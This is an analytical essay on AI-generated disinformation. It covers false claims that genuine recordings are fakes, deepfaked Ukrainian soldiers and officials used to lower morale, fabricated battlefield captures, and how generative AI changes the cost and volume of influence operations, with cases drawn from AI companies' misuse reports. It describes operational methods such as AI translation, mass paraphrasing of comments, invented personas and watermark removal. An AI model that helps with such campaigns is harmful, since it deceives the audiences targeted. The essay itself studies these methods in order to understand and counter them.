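During the war with Iran in 2026, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, after light falling on his palm at a press conference looked like a sixth finger, once a common flaw in AI images. A few days later he posted a video from a café in which he raised both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. The Greek technology journalist Βλαχάκης (2026) reports in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI") that one detection tool rated this genuine video "96.9% AI". Other tools gave different results, and a chatbot reportedly also gave users the wrong answer.

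The new video gave sceptics more to examine. Some asked why the cup stayed full after a large sip, and others compared Netanyahu's ears with those in older photographs. Nobody seems to have surveyed viewers after the video was shown to be genuine, so it is unclear how many changed their minds. Netanyahu wanted people to believe the video, so the case is not an example of the liar's dividend, in which widespread suspicion helps people who are lying. Such suspicion can also hurt people who are telling the truth.

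In September 2025 the United States announced that it had struck a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, and published a video of the strike. According to the American commentary site Liberty Nation, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, wrote that the video was very likely AI-made and described an "almost cartoonish animation". Within two weeks the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, was accusing the United States of murdering the people on board. The government could not easily claim both that the attack had killed people and that the footage of it was fake. The reversal shows which claims officials found useful, but it isn't evidence of what Venezuelans believed.

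In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his post. Only 1.9 percent accepted his claim, and 91.4 percent expressed distrust. Of 106 popular replies to an actual deepfake of Sudan's army chief, 9.4 percent trusted it. The most-liked replies are not a representative sample, and people who believed Ardol may have kept quiet.

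Many of them argued that the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, was too complicated for AI to generate. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but weakens as the technology improves. Others relied on Ardol's reputation, an argument that better AI does not weaken.

False claims that something is AI-made are common among the cases that reach experts. *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), by the human rights organization WITNESS, says that about a third of cases submitted to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS leads, involve authentic material. In one case from Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a genuine recording of his speech had been doctored. The figure includes mistakes by confused audiences as well as denials by politicians. It doesn't show how often people reject genuine material in general,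 because people submit material they are already unsure about.

### Three philosophers on what recordings are for

Philosophers disagree about how much people lose when they can no longer trust recordings. Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) starts from the fact that most of what people know about distant events comes from what others tell them. Recordings make this testimony more reliable in two ways. They can settle disputes, and speakers have a reason to be careful and honest because a recording might exist. A minister who knows that somebody may have recorded a meeting will hesitate to lie about it. If recordings stop settling disputes, that reason weakens even for speakers whom nobody has recorded. On this view, the damage could be gradual and widespread even if no deepfake deceived anyone.

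*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Don Fallis, 2021) describes the loss as a reduction in the information that videos carry. A video carries information about an event if it is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it didn't. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a minister took a bribe. If a convincing video would surface half the time when the bribe was real and 1 percent of the time when it wasn't, seeing one should raise the viewer's estimate to 85 percent. If easily made fakes increase the 1 percent to 10 percent, the estimate should rise only to 36 percent. As with the mixture of genuine and fake clips in the discussion of flooding, the loss affects careful viewers as well as careless ones. Viewers can limit it only by finding a way to tell genuine videos from fakes.

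Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that people could rely on photographs because photographers, editors and others followed shared rules about how to make and use them, and penalized those who broke the rules. Recordings never earned trust just by being recordings, and photographers staged and retouched pictures from the early days of the medium. Deepfakes make the rules easier to break, but communities have dealt with new forms of fakery before and can adapt again.

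Fallis and Habgood-Coote are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Fallis describes what viewers lose when they have only the clip to go on, while Habgood-Coote describes what else they can rely on, such as a reliable broadcaster vouching for it.

A 2023 court case supports Habgood-Coote. The Brennan Center recounts that Tesla's lawyers, defending the company over a fatal crash, argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. Musk made the remarks at a 2016 conference, and the recording had been on YouTube for years. According to Βλαχάκης, the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath. The court could question Musk himself, so it did not need to judge the video by its appearance.

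Rini's concern is harder to answer when no such institution is available. Recordings that catch powerful people often come from bystanders or anonymous leakers, who have no reputation to support them and may be in danger if they come forward. WITNESS (2026) says that denials put the burden of proof on human rights and humanitarian workers. Social practices may adapt well for a newspaper's footage but poorly for a villager's phone video of a massacre. The experiments on denials do not test whether speakers have become less honest, as Rini's argument would predict.

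### Exploiting doubt and spreading it

Ardol and Tesla's lawyers each used existing doubt to try to discredit particular recordings and change what people believed about one event. They did not need people to distrust recordings in general. An influence operation can instead aim to increase the doubt, so that people give up on a whole class of evidence, such as footage from a war. In the earlier model, this lowers *q*, people's estimate of the chance that checking would settle a question.

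Individual denials don't seem to advance the operation's aims much. Schiff and colleagues found that a false dismissal did not significantly change trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no significant change compared with an apology. Participants who thought the genuine video was fake did trust the media less, but they may have distrusted it to begin with. These experiments tested one denial at a time, so they don't show what years of repeated denials might do.

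Operators have used a more direct method, the false debunking. In March 2022, ProPublica and researchers at Clemson University identified videos that claimed to expose Ukrainian fakes about the Russian invasion, but they found no sign that the supposed fakes had circulated beforehand. A viewer who had never seen a fake could come away from such a video distrusting footage of destroyed Russian equipment. Hameleers and Marquart tested similar false fact-checks, but theirs attacked a real video.

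Official statements can be hard to classify. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest but did not identify the images, according to *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). Fakes may well have been circulating, and his statement is not evidence of an operation. But nobody can check a claim about unnamed images, and people could use it to dismiss any genuine clip they disliked.

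A denial by the person in a recording is weak evidence of an operation, because that person has an obvious motive to deny it even if no operation exists. Coordinated accounts that cast doubt on many unrelated recordings are stronger evidence, as is a "debunking" of a clip that nobody had posted.

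## Lowering morale in wartime

People can lose the will to continue a war even if they believe every genuine recording from it. Morale is soldiers' willingness to stay at their posts and follow orders under fire, and civilians' willingness to put up with danger, shortages and the absence of relatives and to keep supporting the war.

Morale can fall without anyone believing a falsehood, as in the earlier example of an accurate report about a damaged power station. People can also become exhausted without changing their minds. A soldier who has gone two years without leave may be as sure of victory as ever but unable to face another month.

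### Shils and Janowitz on the German army

The best-known study of why soldiers keep fighting is *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz. Both had worked in Allied psychological warfare and wanted to explain why German units in the west held together when defeat was clearly coming. They drew on interrogations near the front, longer interviews in the rear, regular opinion polls of prisoners, and captured documents.

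Shils and Janowitz concluded that most soldiers fought for the small group they lived with. Men generally kept resisting as long as their unit had leaders they trusted, met their basic needs, and gave them affection and respect. Deserters were mostly men who had never fitted in. One captured sergeant laughed when an interrogator asked about his men's political opinions, and said soldiers in their holes were happy to survive another day.

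Allied leaflets attacking the Nazi leadership made little impression on German soldiers. In the winter of 1944–45, prisoners best remembered the leaflets that promised good treatment to anyone who surrendered. These leaflets were most likely to work on men whose unit had already broken up. A soldier in an intact unit might think the war was lost and still stay, because leaving would endanger his friends.

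The evidence is clearly biased, because the interviewees were men who had been willing or forced to surrender, and they had good reason to play down their politics in front of their captors. Even so, about 60 percent of the prisoners polled as late as January 1945 said they still trusted Hitler, which weakens the idea that politics hardly mattered. The historian Omer Bartov made a broader objection in *Hitler's Army* (1991). On the eastern front, casualties destroyed small groups faster than new ones could form, yet the army fought on for years. Bartov attributes this to Nazi indoctrination and brutal discipline, including the execution of some 15,000 German soldiers by their own side.

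Bartov's objection weakens the claim that small groups explain everything, but it isn't evidence that the leaflets worked. If he is right, years of propaganda from the soldiers' own government mattered a great deal, but a few enemy leaflets still had little effect.

Operators can now reach soldiers and their families by phone with AI-generated videos of people who look like fellow soldiers. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers on TikTok* (2025) describes a series of clips from December 2025 that showed AI-generated soldiers at various points on the Ukrainian front. They talked about collapsing defences, chaos in their units and commanders who did not care. By Shils and Janowitz's reasoning, soldiers' trust in their commanders is a better target than their politics. But soldiers know their own commander, so the clips seem more likely to affect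 families at home. Fact-checkers at the Ukrainian group Detector Media noticed that some of the fake soldiers stressed the wrong syllable of "Kupiansk", the city they were supposedly defending.

### Weeping and surrendering soldiers

The first large wave of such videos came in November 2025, as Russian forces closed in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in eastern Ukraine. Dozens of AI-made clips showed Ukrainian soldiers laying down their weapons or crying on their way to the front. Together they drew millions of views, according to an AFP report published by Prothom Alo, *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. The clips spread on TikTok, Instagram, Telegram, Facebook and X before the platforms intervened, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025).

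In one clip, a sobbing man in a military vehicle says that he is 23, has been mobilized and does not want to die. The German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2025) found the clip in a dozen languages, with at least 1.8 million views on a single Hungarian X account. It apparently came from a TikTok channel called @fantomoko, which had posted dozens like it. Most of the channel's clips had a few thousand views, but the most popular had more than 2.1 million.

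The story was factually wrong, since Ukraine does not conscript men under 25, and the clips contained many signs of fabrication. The man's helmet did not match Ukrainian equipment, and a face search led DW to a Russian video streamer. Another recurring face belonged to Aleksei Gubanov, a critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York and said that somebody had used his likeness without his consent. Some clips still carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Giorgio Patrini, head of the detection company Sensity AI, told Euronews (2025) that someone had removed it from others. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, also relied on a watermark to debunk clips that supposedly showed thousands of soldiers surrendering in Pokrovsk.

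NBC News examined 21 of the clips and said their makers were unknown, according to Scroll.media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, saw signs of a coordinated network promoting Kremlin narratives. That may be right, but similar videos of crying American soldiers have had a commercial purpose. In one, the soldier promotes a "shop link". Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the experiments on politicians' denials, told PolitiFact that economic motives drive many of the accounts that post such videos.

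The caption languages suggest more about the intended audience than about who made the videos. Most of the surrender videos on TikTok had foreign captions, and the Center concluded that they were meant to persuade foreigners that Ukraine was losing and that aid was pointless, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reports. A further aim was to demoralize Ukrainians. If the Center is right, researchers should look for most of the effect by asking Germans or Italians whether they still support sending weapons, rather than by polling people in Kyiv.

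### Fake Ukrainians for Ukrainian viewers

By spring 2026, some of the most popular clips addressed Ukrainians directly. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026) describes three such clips that the news outlet Hromadske investigated with the Ukrainian analysis groups LetsData and Molfar.

| Posted | Fabricated speaker | Message | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April, TikTok | Soldier | Zelenskyy will not stop the war until nobody is left | 425,000 |
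| 1 May, TikTok | Rabbi | Draft dodgers should lose their citizenship, because Ukraine belongs to "us, real Ukrainians" | 557,000 |
| 7 May, Facebook | Soldier | Why make this sacrifice while "they" build a third house on the French Riviera? | 915,000 |

The clips of the two soldiers make the war seem endless or not worth the sacrifice, which is demoralization in the strict sense. The rabbi's message relies on an antisemitic trope and is closer to polarization. Hromadske and its partners attribute all three clips to Russian propaganda. Molfar lists signs of a fake, including lips out of sync with the sound, speakers with no name or unit, and the same video appearing at once on dozens of new accounts. It also warns that operators use empty or stolen accounts to add views in the first hours, so the figures in the table probably overstate how many people watched.

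A fact-checker can show that the soldier in the Facebook video does not exist, but there is little to refute in the soldier's question. AI-made street interviews offer even less to refute. In Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos to promote narrative*, the Center for Countering Disinformation describes clips in which "ordinary Ukrainians" give uniformly pessimistic views on the war, mobilization or peace talks. A real person might hold any of these opinions, but the clips give the false impression that everybody does. People who think their neighbours have given up have less reason to carry on.

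Deepfakes of officials use a real person's authority to spread calls for surrender. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) recounts that hackers put a surrender message on a Ukrainian television news ticker in March 2022, on the same day that the fake Zelenskyy video appeared. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated videos in which two Ukrainian members of parliament seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information online, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). NewsGuard exposed the clips and identified the channels that spread them, but that does not establish who made them. The article suggests that such clips weaken trust even among people who do not fully believe them, but it offers no evidence from viewers.

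Some of these fakes are crude. Detector Media found that an earlier one showed a former official, Rostyslav Shurma, urging peace on Russia's terms in Ukrainian mixed with Russian phrases, with a face that did not match his voice. Others make up for poor quality by drawing on a real hardship. Ukrinform's *Russian fake news* describes a deepfake that exploited a real heating shortage by showing the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Stefanchuk, announcing an invented rule that only families with men in the armed forces would get heating.

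### Captures that did not happen

Russian soldiers were staging captures of villages before they had AI to help. *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that small groups would slip between Ukrainian positions, unfurl a flag in front of a drone camera, and then flee or die. These videos misled people about who controlled a village but did show that soldiers had reached it, whereas AI can fake a capture without anyone going there.

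The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counts at least 35 suspected clips between 1 June and 30 August 2026. Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. Such software misjudged Netanyahu's café video, so its results are most convincing when visible errors and independent maps support them.

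On 27 July a military blogger called Divgen posted a clip of a Russian soldier raising a flag in Bilyi Kolodyaz, a settlement in the Kharkiv region. The soldier was far too large for his surroundings and then vanished. The Insider reports that analysts at GeoConfirmed, a project that locates war footage, concluded that someone had added him to genuine film from a reconnaissance drone, and that the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState still showed the settlement under full Ukrainian control. Checking the location would not have exposed the fake, because the drone really had filmed Bilyi Kolodyaz. The Institute for the Study of War therefore advises analysts to examine the soldiers and flags instead of the landscape.

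The institute describes the production of these clips as a "grassroots effort" by several bloggers and some military units, but also as part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable, an aim close to the deterrence in Komov's list. In May it had put more emphasis on the campaign, as UNITED24 Media reported at the time. The two descriptions are compatible if units make the videos for their own reasons and the state then uses them. The Defence Ministry reposted several, including one of a soldier waving a flag from a window in Dobropillia. Commanders had prematurely told Putin that they had taken Dobropillia. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2026. It quotes the analyst Ruslan Leviev, who says the video is recognizable as a fake because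 the flag suddenly seems to be attached to its pole by the opposite edge.

In spring 2026, a Russian video showed soldiers of Ukraine's 81st brigade surrendering and raising a Russian flag in the village of Piskunivka. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation called the video an AI fabrication, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*. On 27 August, Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, announced the village's capture, and detection software flagged several scenes in the accompanying footage as possibly AI-generated.

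Ukrainian troops who hold a village will not believe that they have lost it, so these clips are more likely to convince people far away. The White House may have been one audience. At least four suspected clips of Kostyantynivka appeared on 3 and 4 July, when Putin was claiming large gains in the city. His aide Yuriy Ushakov said that Putin stressed its capture in a call with Donald Trump on 4 July, although nobody has shown that the videos influenced Trump. Putin also exaggerates without any video. He claimed gains of 1,301 square kilometres for September 2026, while a pro-Russian mapping project estimated 177.

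### Careers, dismissals and self-deception

The most important audience for a regiment's claims of success may be its own headquarters. The Institute for the Study of War found that one blogger repeatedly credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with capturing villages more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. In March, a Ukrainian military observer had said that the brigade's superiors were investigating it for exaggerated reports. People familiar with the Kremlin told the *Financial Times* that Putin's demand for breakthroughs gives commanders a reason to invent them.

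Two reports suggest that commanders can also lose their posts for inventing advances. On 30 July 2026 a source who covers Russia's northern grouping of forces claimed that the grouping's commander had dismissed the head of the 127th regiment and a battalion commander over the Bilyi Kolodyaz video. In December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed a different regiment's commander, near Dobropillia, for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances. The Institute for the Study of War treats this second report as unconfirmed, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The first report also depends on a single source.

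If the July report is true, the army punished the commander over the fake video even though the Defence Ministry repeated the video's claim. About a week after the video appeared, the ministry announced the "liberation" of Bilyi Kolodyaz, while Ukraine's general staff said that Russian troops were still 10 kilometres away. The commander may therefore have been punished for embarrassing his superiors, since Russian bloggers were openly mocking the video.

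False reports can do the Russian army practical harm, so a clip meant to discourage Ukrainians can end up helping them. A source told the *Financial Times* that a claim passes from a colonel to a general and on to the general staff, which then orders troops to hold the captured ground and take the next objective. If the troops are not there, headquarters might withhold artillery fire to protect them, or send supplies down a road the enemy controls.

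If a captain orders a video to please a colonel, it can succeed without lowering Ukrainian morale. Researchers who count every fake flag video as an attack on Ukrainian morale will therefore overestimate the scale of that attack.

### Whether Ukrainian morale fell

Since May 2022, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has repeatedly asked Ukrainians whether Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace as soon as possible, or should not do so under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer. It interviews adults by telephone in government-controlled areas.

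| KIIS poll | May give up some territory | Under no circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 10% | 82% |
| May 2023 | 10% | 84% |
| December 2023 | 19% | 74% |
| May 2024 | 32% | 55% |
| December 2024 | 38% | 51% |
| May–June 2025 | 38% | 52% |

Opinion clearly changed, but nearly all of the change came before the first large wave of AI-generated soldiers in November 2025. The period from mid-2023 to the end of 2024 included a failed counteroffensive, a long delay in American aid, a tougher mobilization law and heavy attacks on power stations. Accepting a loss of territory also doesn't necessarily mean low morale, since someone might accept that peace will eventually require it and still want to fight on for better terms.

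KIIS also asks how long people are prepared to endure the war, which is a closer measure of morale. The share answering "as long as necessary" fell from 73 percent in February 2024 to 57 percent in December 2024, then recovered to a little over 60 percent by autumn 2025. It was about the same in December 2025, after the videos of weeping soldiers had drawn millions of views, and no lower in late January 2026, during severe power cuts.

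Soldiers' morale needs a separate measure. Between the start of the full-scale invasion and autumn 2025, Ukrainian prosecutors opened more than 200,000 cases of absence without leave. Those absences suggest a serious problem, but they too came before the November clips, and exhaustion and poor commanders are more obvious causes.

Willingness to endure might have risen further without the clips, so steady polls do not prove that the clips failed. Each wave also coincided with more important events. In November 2025, the US proposed a peace plan that required Ukraine to give up land, and a corruption scandal forced out the president's chief of staff. When the lawmakers' deepfakes appeared in August 2026, Ukrainians were still reacting to Zelenskyy's dismissal of a popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and the street protests that followed. Fornusek (2026), in *Russian disinformation tests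 its Ukraine election playbook*, reports that Russian propaganda portrayed those protests both as a Western-run farce and as proof that support for the war was collapsing.

Operators choose when to act, which makes a simple comparison over time even less reliable. Pro-Russian networks stepped up their work during the winter of 2025–26, while attacks on the energy system left people without heating at −20 °C, according to *Results of pro-Russian disinformation monitoring (December–February 2026)* (2026), from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. If the cold had lowered morale that winter, analysts could have wrongly blamed the videos. Comparing regions might instead understate the videos' effect. People without electricity watch fewer videos, so the regions with the worst power cuts could have both the lowest morale and the least exposure.

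National polls are also too small to detect a plausible effect. Suppose government-controlled Ukraine has 25 million adults, and each of the French Riviera clip's 915,000 views came from a different one. Fewer than 4 percent of adults would have seen it. If watching it made them 10 percentage points less likely to say they would endure the war as long as necessary, the national figure would fall by less than 0.4 points. The margin of error on a change between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4 points. Each poll would need roughly 275,000 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that small. Many clips together could have a larger effect, and Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says* cites Sensity AI's count of more than 1,000 synthetic videos, but nobody knows how much their audiences overlap.

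### Isolating the effect

A randomized experiment would solve most of these problems. A platform could hide known demoralizing fake videos from a random group of Ukrainian users for a month, since showing such videos to people under bombardment would be hard to justify. Without mentioning the videos, pollsters would then ask this group and other users how likely they thought success was, whether they would go on enduring the war, and perhaps whether they had recently donated to the army. Both groups would live through the same casualties, power cuts and negotiations, so a reliable difference in their answers would be due to the videos.

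The study would have to be large. If hiding the clips reduced the share of users who saw any from 40 to 10 percent, and seeing them lowered willingness to endure by 5 points, the two groups would differ by only 1.5 points, and the pollsters would need about 16,000 people in each. Users could also hear about the clips from friends, so it might be better to hide them in some towns and not in others, which would require an even larger sample. The method suits TikTok, which chooses what its users see, better than Telegram, where people mostly follow channels they have picked.

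An ordinary survey experiment would be enough to test whether a fake video reduces foreign audiences' support for aid more than accurate bad news does. One group would see nothing, a second would read an accurate report about Ukraine's shortage of soldiers, and a third would watch an AI-generated video of a soldier weeping about the same shortage. The researchers would reveal at the end that the video was fake. If support for aid fell equally in the second and third groups, the bad news alone would be enough to explain the drop.

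## What generative AI changes in the cost and volume of operations

The weeping-soldier clips from Ukraine were cheap to make and easy to translate, but most of those on the channel DW traced drew only a few thousand views. An operation has to produce material, translate it, invent people or outlets to publish it, distribute it, and win some attention. Generative AI has clearly made the first three stages cheaper. It has helped less with distribution, and it cannot increase the time people have to read or watch.

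Before generative AI, publishing at high volume required a large staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that targeted the 2016 American election, employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, across 470 pages, accounts and groups (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*). A single Russian-linked website, DC Weekly, posted 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, or about 660 a week. The two weekly rates are not strictly comparable, because the agency's staff drew memes and ran fake personas, while DC Weekly took most of its stories from other outlets.

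### One website before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and replaced the name of the original outlet. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories. Researchers know the date because the articles stopped matching their originals, and because one article from that day still included a note that GPT-3 had generated it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after the change.

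Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. The operators had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before those months as their baseline, which gives a more cautious estimate. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, had changed at the same time.

Lower writing costs probably don't explain much of the increase, because copying and pasting already cost almost nothing. AI let the operators use a wider range of sources. They could translate Russian state media into English, or rewrite an ordinary Fox News story to sound cynical about the American government and NATO. Some published articles still contained notes from the model about the slant it had been told to use. Other notes included an importance score for each source article, which suggests that AI was also helping to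 choose the stories.

The range of topics seems to have widened as well. Wack and colleagues measured it with entropy, the formula used in the MH17 example to measure how widely a person's belief was spread. They calculated entropy for each article, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but it doesn't measure the range across the whole site. A site that devoted every article to a different single topic would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth, and so is a second test, in which a language model scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned certain subjects. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The rise in guns remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

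To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a set of ten from each period. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main point. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. This was a demanding comparison for AI because people had written the older articles. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, also found that GPT-3 could match real propaganda when a person edited its instructions or selected the best results. Current models write far better than GPT-3.

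Most of DC Weekly's thousands of articles were cheap to produce and served to make the site look real. Its operators also used the site to plant more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. The site's greatest known success was one of these, a carefully made story claiming that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Members of Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it.

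### Translation, identities and distribution

In August 2025 the network analysis company Graphika identified 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, very probably run from China, that republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and other languages. The operators used AI to summarize and translate the articles and to design logos for the sites. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) note in Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* that some of the images still carried the CGTN logo, which revealed the source. A small team can now use AI to publish in languages that none of its members speak, but they can't check the text for embarrassing mistakes.

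AI has also made fake identities cheaper. Spamouflage, a pro-China operation that Graphika has followed since 2019, has used AI for profile pictures, an American persona on X, and news presenters whose lips did not match their words. Another operation, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of which imitated media outlets or political organizations. AI can also rewrite one message in many ways. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines this method. Readers who would recognize a copied comment might take the rewritten versions for separate opinions. In experiments that Paul and Matthews cite, several speakers were more persuasive than one because their opinions seemed separate.

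Distribution is harder to automate. An operator needs accounts that platforms won't remove, followers who are real people, or an outlet that already has readers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed seven well-documented operations in detail, along with several others, and concluded that AI had made operations faster and larger, but that their quality stayed low and engagement from real users was limited. They found poor grammar, broken text and stiff synthetic presenters, and wrote that predictions of more convincing operations had been "largely overstated".

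That conclusion has two limits. Researchers can only review operations that somebody caught, and sloppy ones are easier to catch. The review also dates from November 2025, and AI video and writing have improved a good deal since then. Better tools should remove many of the flaws, though they will not fix operators' carelessness about logos.

### Why confusion gains more, and how attention limits the gain

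Cheap production should help confusion operations more than persuasion. A persuasive campaign needs each item to be fairly credible and all of them to support the same account, whereas a campaign meant to confuse can use items that contradict each other, including some that are implausible. Wack and colleagues make the similar point that flooding does not require credible content.

Suppose a writer needs 60 minutes to draft an article, and an editor needs 20 more to check that it is believable and consistent with the rest of the campaign. If AI cuts drafting to one minute, a persuasion campaign's time per article falls from 80 minutes to 21, and the same staff can produce 3.8 times as much. A confusion campaign that skips the editor goes from 60 minutes to one, and can produce 60 times as much. This advantage depends on AI being better at drafting than at checking. If AI could also do the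 editor's work in a minute, the persuasion campaign could produce 40 times as much, which would close most of the gap.

The difference then shrinks because readers have limited attention. In a hypothetical case, independent outlets publish 90 items a day on a subject, the operation publishes 10, and a reader picks 10 at random.

| Operation | Items a day | Items the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1.0 |
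| Persuasion, with an editor | 38 | 3.0 |
| Confusion, without an editor | 600 | 8.7 |

The confusion campaign publishes about 16 times as much as the persuasion campaign but reaches this reader only three times as often. However much it publishes, it can fill at most all ten of the items the reader sees. A reader who goes straight to a familiar newspaper sees none of it, and a platform that shows people what others have liked will rank most of it low.

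In Edmond and Lu's model, cheaper manipulation leaves citizens worse informed only once its cost falls below a threshold. This is the cost of distorting what people actually see, and it has probably fallen much less than the cost of writing an article.

### What the EU counted

The best-known figure for AI use in these operations comes from the European Union's diplomatic service. Its fourth report on foreign information manipulation (EEAS, 2026) found AI-related techniques in 147 of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025, or 27 percent, up from 41 incidents in 2024.

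An incident here is an action by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive. It might be a single fake video that many accounts share. The EEAS counted an incident as AI-related if the operators used AI to produce or distribute the content. A real video with a cloned voice would count once, and so would a network that posted thousands of AI-written comments. The 27 percent figure is therefore a share of incidents, not of the material produced or the views it received.

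The EEAS also does not monitor every region or language, and it describes its data as selective and not representative. X accounted for 88 percent of the items it recorded, partly because other large platforms restrict access to their data. The EEAS attributed 29 percent of incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. It left the other 65 percent unattributed, though it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Some of the rise from 41 to 147 may come from analysts looking harder for AI. But AI-written text often leaves no trace, so the true share could easily be higher than 27 percent.

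Like Graphika, the EEAS found that much of the AI material was poor and attracted few real users. It concluded that operators wanted "not precision but presence", meaning a constant flow of material without a clearly defined audience. Such a flow would suit an attempt to confuse people, but it would also suit a contractor paid by the item, like the Social Design Agency with its monthly targets for comments. When the EEAS classified the aims of the incidents it attributed to Russia, the most common were to distort how people see existing information and to divide societies.

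### What AI companies saw in 2026

AI companies can observe operators at work, which outside researchers rarely can. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report describes nine influence cases, from countries including Russia, Iran and Turkey, according to the American broadcaster WDBO. In some, groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and promoted the same political view over a week. Others used Claude for planning. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles in bulk.

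OpenAI published a series of similar cases during the year:

- In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-war Russian network. They translated posts and wrote batches of short comments, which accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world then published. In the same month, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.
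- In June, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) exposed a network from China that had joined the American argument over building data centres.
- In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) dealt with Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes the most informative case. Russian operators had set up a Social Research Center in Latin America, fronted by an invented woman called Mia Clark. It claimed to be a platform for research on the Indian diaspora and recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of the work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

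OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which grades from 1 to 6 how far material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. They also used it to create fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Much of what the centre published was original research that its employees had done in good faith.

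The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation became more active after the war between the United States and Iran began. The operators also used AI to write large numbers of social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. The articles probably did better because real editors accepted them and the outlets already had readers.

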